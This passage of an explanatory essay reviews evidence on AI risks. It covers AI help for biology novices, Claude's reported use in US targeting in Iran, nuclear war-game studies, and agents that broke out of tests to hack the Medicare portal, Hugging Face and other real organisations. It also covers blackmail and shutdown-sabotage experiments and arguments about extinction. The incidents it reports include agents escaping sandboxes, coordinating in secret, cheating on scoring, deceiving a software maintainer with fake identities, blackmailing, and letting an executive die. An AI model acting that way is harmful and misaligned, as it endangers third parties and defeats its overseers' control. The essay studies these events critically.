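Four people with models and five people without them completed the core tasks. Everyone had expected far more people to succeed and the models to more than double the success rate.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like theirs would have detected it only 36% of the time. The rates of 5.2% and 6.6% therefore show that very few novices finished with or without a model, but they don't establish that models made no difference.

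The partial results favour the models somewhat. People with models succeeded with the cells about six days sooner. The difference in success rates on that task was just short of statistically significant among all participants, but it was significant among those who kept attending (79.7% against 62.5%). Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them.

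The researchers then fitted a single statistical model to the results of all the tasks. They estimated that a language model makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The language models might have made people a quarter less likely to succeed or more than doubled their chances, and the best guess is a modest improvement. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

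The estimated improvement for the three core tasks together is only a factor of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). If the tasks were independent, a factor of 1.42 on each would multiply to 2.9 for all three. The combined estimate is probably lower because the same able people tend to succeed at every task, with or without help.

### Why the models didn't help more

The participants averaged 23 prompts a day. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for the cell work. For the DNA work, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so people with models were no more likely to get their first orders right, though they placed them sooner.

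Both groups said that YouTube helped them most, more than any single language model. Watching someone handle a dish of cells makes it easier to learn how to do it without contaminating them. Over the weeks, the people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them increasingly believed they were missing out.

This partly supports the sceptics. Hong and colleagues measured the difference between a model and the rest of the internet, which is what Noah Smith's old comparison with a search engine was about. In mid-2025 that difference was small for beginners doing laboratory work but large for problems on a computer. A model of that generation therefore lowered the knowledge barrier a good deal and the skill barrier only a little.

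This evidence has limits. Someone with some training can judge a model's suggestions and ask better questions, and may gain more than a beginner. A real attacker could also study at home and take longer than eight weeks. On the other hand, the participants had a stocked laboratory and free materials, and nobody asked them to combine the tasks into one project, or to test or release anything.

The trial's bigger limitation is that it tested older models. Participants mostly used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 available for the last two weeks. Better models and specialised software can fix errors such as wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues say that newer biology systems already make fewer of them. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public, so we don't know how much of the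 gap between performance on written tests and in the laboratory remains.

### The companies' own verdicts

OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" in biology and chemistry since July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent. In its safety rules, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat, and the label requires extra safeguards. The company said at the time that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and was applying the label as a precaution.

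Anthropic has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic training make known weapons, and it treats its strongest models as having reached it. A second threshold is for models that could help with new weapons capable of much more damage than past catastrophes. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that neither model had crossed the second threshold, but said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with plenty of resources.

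In both cases the company set the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, and decided whether its own product had passed. It has a reason to find that the product falls below the threshold, since safeguards cost money and annoy customers. Emily Bender would add that calling a product dangerously powerful is also good advertising. Both motives are real, and outsiders can't tell how far they offset each other.

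Hong's trial gives a partial check on the "High" label, because it was under way when OpenAI applied it. Novices with models of that summer didn't do noticeably better in the laboratory. That makes a dramatic effect on complete beginners unlikely, but an effect of two and a half times on a typical task would still fit the data, and OpenAI's definition covers people with more training than most of Hong's participants had. (The trial isn't wholly independent of the industry. One of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which had a seat on the advisory board but no control over the design.)

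The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led with more than 100 other experts, notes that in 2025 several developers released models with stronger safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It also says that it is hard to know how much practical barriers still hold people back. The developers' uncertainty reflects the limits of their tests as much as the abilities of their models, and one laboratory trial has not changed that.

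### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely it is that humans will cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% a year if language models came to match a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the experts expected models to reach that level after 2030, but a check arranged by the institute found that the model o3 already had.

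Over 30 years, a yearly chance of 0.3% adds up to about 9%, and a yearly chance of 1.5% to about 36%. If an event would kill at least 100,000 people, raising its yearly chance by 1.2 percentage points adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, although nearly every year would pass with no deaths from such an event.

These estimates are opinions, and the laboratory trial gives a reason to think they are too high. Experts and superforecasters expected models to more than double novices' success in that trial, and the models didn't. They may have made a similar mistake about epidemics, by assuming that a model that does well on a written test will help people do the work. But the forecasters also expected models to gain the relevant knowledge years later than they did. I wouldn't put much trust in the 1.5% estimate, though I would trust it more than an estimate of zero.

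The experts also thought most of the extra risk was avoidable. Their median estimate fell back to 0.4% a year if AI companies kept the most capable models on their own computers, with strong safeguards, and firms that make DNA to order checked what they were making and who was buying it.

The first measure is already becoming less reliable. Reflection released Beam as an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. By the company's own figures, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, leaving about one in nine. People who run a model on their own machine can also retrain it to refuse less, and no company is monitoring their use or able to ban their account. A check on DNA orders doesn't depend on which model the customer used, or whether they used one.

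## Are language models being used in decisions about armed force?

Language models already help the American military choose what to bomb. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used Anthropic's model Claude inside a program called the Maven Smart System. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

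### Claude in the Iran war

Most of what the public knows about Claude's role comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Washington Post. The data company Palantir makes Maven, which analyses classified information from satellites, surveillance and other sources. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), summarising the Post's account, reports that Maven and Claude proposed hundreds of targets as planners prepared the attack, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. They also helped assess the damage after each strike. The Pentagon didn't immediately respond to the Post's questions, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment.

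The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* describes further uses reported by the Guardian. Palantir's system recommends weapons, taking into account stock levels and past performance against similar targets, and uses automated reasoning to assess whether a strike is legal. These accounts don't separate Claude's work from that of Palantir's other software.

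Commanders made decisions after the system proposed targets, according to Soha's *Quân đội Mỹ sử dụng Claude AI trong chiến dịch Iran*, a Vietnamese summary of the Post's reporting. So the reports describe software that gives advice rather than firing by itself. They don't include how long officers spent on each target or what evidence they looked at. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but sets no minimum time for that judgement.

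Project Maven began as software that analysed drone images and videos to pick out possible targets, and a language model was added later. Software like the original can label a shape as a truck but can't summarise a report or draft a plan. According to Mail.ru's *WP*, a Russian summary of the same reporting, American forces used earlier versions during the withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 and to support Israel after the attacks of October 2023, and the Pentagon started adding Claude in late 2024. Strikes planned with the earlier versions therefore aren't evidence about language models. Even now, a wrong target could come from the image software, an old map or a bad informant rather than the language model.

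America's enemies can use the same models. In September, Anthropic reported that someone linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Hours before the bombing began, Donald Trump announced that government agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave them six months to remove it. Talks between the company and the Pentagon had collapsed over the winter. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person approving the target.

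In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally gives only to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. It used two legal powers, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government, finding that it had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising the government. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other power. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the department considered necessary.

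The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Her words appear in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a copy of an ABC News story.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major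 rulings that favoured the government. The court doesn't appear to have decided by early December.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that the department no longer uses Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his interview with CNBC. Michael complained that Anthropic's terms also forbid weapons development and "battlefield management applications", which go beyond the two uses at the centre of the dispute. Ranking targets during a war sounds a lot like battlefield management, and the public accounts don't explain how Claude came to do that work if the terms forbade it.

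The courts will decide how far the Pentagon can punish a supplier for limiting its product, but not whether the military uses language models. According to Anews, the military planned to keep Claude only until it had a replacement.

### War games with nuclear weapons

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they lead a country in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which one model played all eight invented countries in each game. On each of 14 simulated days, each country could send messages and choose from 27 actions, ranging from disarmament to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten games for each of five models in each of three scenarios.

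None of the models became significantly more peaceful over the course of a game. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1% to 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% for GPT-4-Base. GPT-4-Base, a version that had only the first stage of training, justified one attack partly with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

All of those models are now obsolete. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced its intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one, and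 only the side whose move was replaced knew it was an accident.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for a battlefield. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
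| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and a large nuclear campaign, and the accident rule escalated each choice to all-out war. No model ever picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. A company that tested it only without deadlines would have thought it very cautious.

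*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with less alarming results. It put 151 scenarios to eight models, varying details such as which country the model was advising, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using either kind of force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

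The two results are closer than they look, because Payne counted games and Jensen's team counted single answers. Payne's two-player games averaged nearly 16 turns, or about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47). The rest of the gap is probably because each side in the games reacts to the other's attacks and one side has to win.

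### What a game can show about a real command

The 95% figure does not measure the chance that a real government would use nuclear weapons on a model's advice. Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and that his scenarios are deliberately artificial. Some of his instructions encouraged aggression, for example by telling a leader that "this opportunity may not come again". Neither Payne nor Jensen's team had human players for comparison. In an earlier game about a conflict between the United States and China, cited by Jensen's team, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but that game had no nuclear options.

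The games also test a different task from the one Claude reportedly did in Iran, which was to help list and rank targets in a war that political leaders had already decided to fight. A model could be bad at nuclear strategy and good at finding missile launchers, or the reverse.

The experiments do show that the models answer inconsistently, which would matter in an office as much as in a game. Jensen's team asked every question five times, and the models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked only once might assume the model would always give that answer. Consistency alone isn't enough, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

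Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those promises cover the final decision, but they don't stop a model from writing the summary that a president reads beforehand.

### Does human approval remove the danger?

On one view, a language model in a headquarters is no more dangerous than a junior analyst who is sometimes wrong, because a list of coordinates kills nobody until an officer orders an attack. The officer is responsible for that order, and if he doubts an entry, he can ask for a newer photograph or cross it off. People did overrule the false alarms of the Cold War.

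That works if the officer has enough time and some information that didn't come from the machine. One thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but each check could have taken longer, because planners had prepared targets before the war and several officers can work at once. If each check took half an hour, 21 officers working around the clock could finish 1,000 in a day. We'd need to know how many people did the checking, which the public accounts don't include.

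There is reason to think the checks were short. Academics told the Guardian that AI had cut the time needed to plan complex strikes from days or weeks to minutes or seconds, which they call "decision compression". Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but the people behind them may not be able to keep up.

People also tend to defer to a machine that is usually right. David Leslie, an ethics professor who has watched demonstrations of military AI, describes one form of this as "cognitive off-loading", in which someone who hasn't done the thinking behind a strike can feel detached from its consequences. Rivera and colleagues warned in 2024 that officers might come to carry out a model's suggestions with little thought, so that its output would in practice determine what they did. Bainbridge's bored factory operators had a similar difficulty. The problem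 is worse if the same system picks the target, ranks it and assesses whether the strike is legal, because the officer is then checking some of the system's output against the rest.

Suppose a system proposes 13,000 targets and 1% of them are wrong. If officers catch 90% of the mistakes, 13 wrong strikes go ahead. If they are rushed and catch only half, 65 do. Human approval prevents many deaths in both cases, but the number depends on staffing and time. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told the Post that people must check a model's output when lives are at stake. To do this, a military could hire more people to check targets or choose fewer targets.

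### Could better information spare civilians?

Supporters of military AI argue that models can take in more information than people and don't act out of fear or anger. In principle, this could save lives. A model could compare a proposed target with recent photographs, maps and lists of schools, and warn an officer that a building beside a barracks is a school. This would resemble the use of the tool in the Nairobi clinics, which checked decisions people had already made.

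There is little evidence that this has happened. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia. He found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm to civilians, and reports that harm increased after its introduction. The software wasn't a language model, and it may not have caused the increase, since other things about the campaign may have changed at the same time. A fair test would compare civilian deaths in similar strikes planned with and without a language model, and no military appears to have published such a comparison.

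A lower error rate might not mean fewer deaths, either. Suppose planners working by hand prepare 1,000 strikes, of which 2% hit civilians by mistake. A system that halves the error rate but lets them prepare 5,000 strikes would cause 50 such mistakes instead of 20. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries currently use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. If so, the number of strikes will rise as accuracy improves.

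### Has a model's error killed anyone in war?

None of these accounts of the Iran war attributes a death to a language model's error. That is weak evidence that no such death has occurred, because the target lists and the records of who approved them are secret.

The case people mention most is a missile strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, early in the war. Iranian state media said it killed 165 people, many of them children. The school seems to have been close to a barracks. International journalists had almost no access to the area and couldn't verify the death toll, and the American military said it was looking into the reports, according to The Decoder. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) interviewed a Ukrainian drone developer who thought the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. His opinion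 isn't evidence that Claude, or any part of Maven, proposed the school as a target.

If Claude helped American forces find and hit more targets than they could have without it, it contributed to deaths without making a mistake, and many of the dead were people the planners meant to kill. Whether those deaths were justified depends on the war. Estimating the number of those deaths would require knowing how many of the 13,000 targets the planners would have found and chosen to strike without Claude.

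## Could a model endanger lives by acting without being told to?

The attackers and military planners in the last two sections asked a model for what they wanted. An agent can also take steps that nobody asked for, because its user sets a goal and lets the model choose how to reach it.

### Once round the loop

Suppose a researcher asks an agent how many hip operations a county's hospitals performed last year.

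1. The software gives the model this goal, along with a list of tools it can use, such as a web browser.
2. The model's output is a line of text that names the browser and the address of the county's statistics page.
3. A program treats that line as a tool call and opens the page.
4. The result is a refusal, because the page is only for registered users. The program adds the refusal to the model's text.
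5. The model produces its next output from this longer text. It might write that the figure isn't public, which ends the loop, or it might write another command.

The refusal is more text for the model to continue, so it doesn't end the loop by itself. What the model does next depends largely on its training. If training rewarded finished tasks without checking how the model finished them, the model is more likely to try again, including in ways the researcher would never have allowed.

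A small chance of overstepping with each command adds up over a long task, as the chance of a mistake does in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. If one command in a thousand oversteps (an invented figure), an agent that issues 500 commands has a 39% chance of overstepping at least once.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent did something very similar in Australia. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

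According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI's review found that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names but no patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". No account of the breach mentions an injury.

OpenAI didn't email the Australian agency about the breach until 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after it happened, although its security team had recorded it by 12 August. The email sat in an inbox until the following afternoon. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

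### The attack on Hugging Face

The Australian agent's task had nothing to do with hacking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, were taking a hacking test, but nobody had told them to attack a real company.

In July OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of them. Agents that were supposed to work alone and offline found weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems, left messages for one another and reached the internet. During the attack, 93% of the exercises they discussed were among the unsolved 198.

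Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Some broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. Most had already obtained the hidden codes by cheating, but some had read that the scoring software also checked how an agent obtained the code. OpenAI's version of the software didn't check this, so days of attacks on a real company couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

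One agent wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, then carried on with the attack after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others wrote that the attack was unethical and took no part.

A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). But agents can break things unintentionally, as they did earlier in July, when their heavy use of one of OpenAI's internal services knocked it out.

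OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or services, and mentions no injury. It also admits to serious lapses. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, and the company wasn't running its usual monitoring of models' written reasoning on these tests. Based on its own later tests, OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, and that the normal ChatGPT set-up can make such behaviour over 100 times rarer.

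### Real companies in a pretend exercise

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the exercise as capture the flag, in which a model has to find secret information on a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left them connected to the internet.

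The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and got into a database. In all four runs its written reasoning recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 put a booby-trapped piece of software in a public library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. It had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
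- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and it blames the faulty test more than the models. That explanation suits the company, but it has some independent support. OpenAI reports that its models also attacked a real site in a test run by the same contractor, Irregular, again because the models accidentally had internet access and the fictional target had a real company's name. The explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well, since that model had recognised that its target was real.

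Anthropic reports no injuries from any of the three break-ins. But if a model mistook a hospital's network for a practice target, its attack could do as much damage as one meant to hurt patients.

### The invented helpers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

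In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several fake identities to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and has found no evidence of harm to anyone.

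AISI's agents were trying to finish the exercise. A mistake in some of the instructions made this look impossible by permitted means, which may have pushed the agents towards other methods, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents mistook the real internet for part of the test. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way that nobody wanted.

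We can't tell from these four episodes how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because most of the agents were taking hacking tests with safeguards removed, and investigators looked hardest at those tests. OpenAI's wider review covered billions of test and training runs, and the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The rate per run is probably tiny, but companies carry out a great many runs.

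### When hospital computers fail

Nobody seems to have died in these incidents, but researchers can estimate how dangerous an intrusion is because criminals have been breaking into hospital computers for years. The attackers usually use ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. Staff lose access to records, scans and test results, and ambulances have to go to other hospitals.

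In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) matched ransomware attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, a public insurance programme that mostly covers people over 65. An attack changes which patients arrive, because ambulances take some of the sickest to other hospitals, so the researchers focused on patients already in hospital when an attack began. Their risk of dying there rose by 35% to 41%.

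Normally about three in 100 Medicare patients die during a hospital stay, so the increase is roughly one extra death per 100. The researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The total for patients of all ages must be higher. However, the estimate rests on a small number of attacks, and hospitals that criminals break into may differ from other hospitals in ways that are hard to correct for.

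Ghafur and colleagues (2019) studied WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak that hit England's National Health Service in May 2017, and found no increase in deaths. Admissions at the infected hospitals fell by about 6%. The worst of the disruption lasted about a week, and Ghafur and colleagues warn that deaths are a crude measure of harm to patients. A short attack might well injure people without raising the death rate detectably.

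Patients at neighbouring hospitals can suffer too. In 2021 ransomware disrupted four hospitals in San Diego for about a month. At two nearby emergency departments that weren't attacked, Dameff and colleagues (2023) counted 47 confirmed strokes during the attack, up from 22 in the four weeks before it. A later study of the same attack looked at people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. That comparison involves only a few dozen patients in one city during a pandemic, so the true effect could be much smaller.

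Individual deaths are hard to attribute to a cyberattack. In 2020 a 78-year-old woman died after ransomware at a Düsseldorf hospital forced her ambulance to drive to another city, but German prosecutors concluded that they couldn't show the delay had killed her. The attackers had apparently meant to hit the university, and they handed over the decryption key once police told them they had hit a hospital instead. In 2025, however, a London hospital trust listed a long wait for a blood test result, caused by a ransomware attack on its laboratory supplier, among the factors that contributed to a patient's death.

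An agent could cause deaths in the same way if it disabled a hospital's systems, even if its task had nothing to do with hospitals. The Medicare breach was far less dangerous, because the portal holds statistics and doctors don't need it to treat patients. The outage at OpenAI is a closer parallel, since the agents brought down a service they were only trying to use.

If an attack disabled software that all of a region's hospitals depend on, ambulances might have nowhere to take patients. Arguing for slower development in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet (quoted in IBTimes UK, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, 2026). When computer failures disrupted American air traffic control and a large bank in November, some people suspected AI. Investigators have so far traced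 the failures to ordinary technical faults, such as a router installation.

### The executive in the server room

Anthropic has also directly tested whether models would let somebody die. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues had 16 leading models from several companies each act as an agent at a fictional firm, with access to its email.

In the most extreme scenario, an executive plans to replace the model with one that has different goals. He then gets trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. An automatic alert will summon help, but the model can cancel it. Most of the models tested would cancel it.

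In a milder scenario, the emails show that the executive who is about to shut the model down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Either the threat of replacement or a conflict over the company's goals could produce harmful behaviour on its own. Instructions not to endanger people reduced this behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

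One objection is that the researchers forced the choice. They removed the harmless ways for the model to protect its goal, and they put the affair and the shutdown in the same small set of emails, which a model trained on thrillers might well treat as a plot to continue. Lynch and colleagues concede most of this. They call the server-room scenario extremely contrived, doubt that a company would let an AI cancel such alerts, and report no real case of this behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) criticises such research more generally for relying on striking anecdotes and weak controls, as studies of ape language did in the 1970s.

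So the 96% figure can't be a forecast of what agents will do in offices. But the experiment shows that safety training hadn't given those models a firm rule against blackmail or letting someone die, since one would have held even in a contrived case.

Some of the models may also have treated the scenario as fiction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that models misbehave only because they think they're in a story. A model that recognises tests may also behave better in them than anywhere else.

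The incidents of 2026 partly answer the objection, because nobody had deliberately cornered those agents and they could have reported that a task was impossible. OpenAI lists tasks without "a safe exit" among the causes of the Hugging Face attack, and now trains models to recognise a broken task and stop.

### The argument for extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that much more capable systems would go much further. Their argument concerns future AI that outdoes people at science, planning and persuasion. In outline:

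1. Developers train such a system instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so it ends up pursuing aims that they didn't choose.
2. It resists correction, because it would achieve less of whatever it aims at if people switched it off or changed its aims.
3. It comes to control things people need to live, such as energy, land and factories, and everyone dies because it uses these for something else or removes people as an obstacle.

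Yudkowsky and Soares think a system could endanger lives without hating anybody. They also think people would get only one real attempt at making such a system safe, since nobody would survive a failure.

The argument's first step relies on a comparison with evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented calorie-free sweeteners. Training may likewise give a model aims that match what developers want during training but differ from it later.

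Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, dispute the related argument that a model is more likely to end up with a bad aim because far more bad aims than good ones would fit the same training. They reply that, by the same reasoning, a network should almost always fail on examples it hasn't seen, because far more wrong rules than right ones fit its training data. Yet networks often do well on new examples. Training favours some solutions over others, so we can infer very little about which one we'll get by counting the possibilities.

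The Hugging Face attack supports a weaker version of the first step. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing hidden files and system settings had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced them. So the company did instil behaviour it didn't want. But the agents were still mostly trying to pass the test OpenAI had set, though by forbidden means, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires a system with goals of its own. The agents came closest to that when some of them stopped working on their own exercises and collected passwords and access for the group.

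In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes the second step. He grants that many aims would give a system some reason to preserve itself, but calculates that an agent with randomly chosen desires would have a much weaker tendency to do so than people usually assume. Whether a system resists being switched off depends on its aims and the choices it has, and some aims would make it indifferent.

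Experiments on the second step are also less clear than they first looked. In 2025 the research group Palisade told models to solve maths problems and to let the computer shut down if it was due to. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in seven of 100 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, repeated the experiment and found that the sabotage disappeared when they told the model that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems. The sabotage seems to have resulted from a conflict between two instructions, and there was no clear sign that the model was trying to preserve itself.

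The 2026 agents got around some attempts to correct them. They restored their message board after OpenAI had cleared it, and Mythos 5 disguised its posts when someone challenged them. But no report describes an agent resisting once people had decided to end its run. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a system would be foolish to resist before it was strong enough to win, but if so, the lack of resistance so far isn't evidence for or against their view.

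Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known critics of the third step. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to spread because organisations had to change how they worked. They distinguish capability from power, meaning control over the world, and argue that an AI gets power only if people hand it over or fail to protect it. They argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less important jobs long before anyone put it in charge of something vital, and that an AI that took instructions disastrously literally would fail at those jobs. They also think people can control systems with imperfect aims by limiting access, watching for odd behaviour and building in ways to shut them down.

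Killing everybody might be hard even for a hostile and powerful system. In RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) considered whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. They couldn't rule it out but found that it would be extremely difficult. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive. The system would also have to keep itself running without the people who now maintain power stations and make computer chips.

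The two camps disagree mainly about whether a system's behaviour in small jobs shows how it will behave in big ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable enough system to behave well until it no longer needs to, in which case trial periods would give false reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor expect problems to show up early, when they are easy to fix. The 2026 incidents did show up early, and companies changed their practices because of them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But the controls they recommend also failed at OpenAI, which should have known better. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

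No agent in these incidents gained control of anything people need to live, so the third step remains conjecture. Agents are now good at hacking, which is one of Baum's warning signs. But they would still have to turn access to computers into lasting control of farms, power stations and factories while people tried to stop them, and nobody has evidence about whether a future system could do that.

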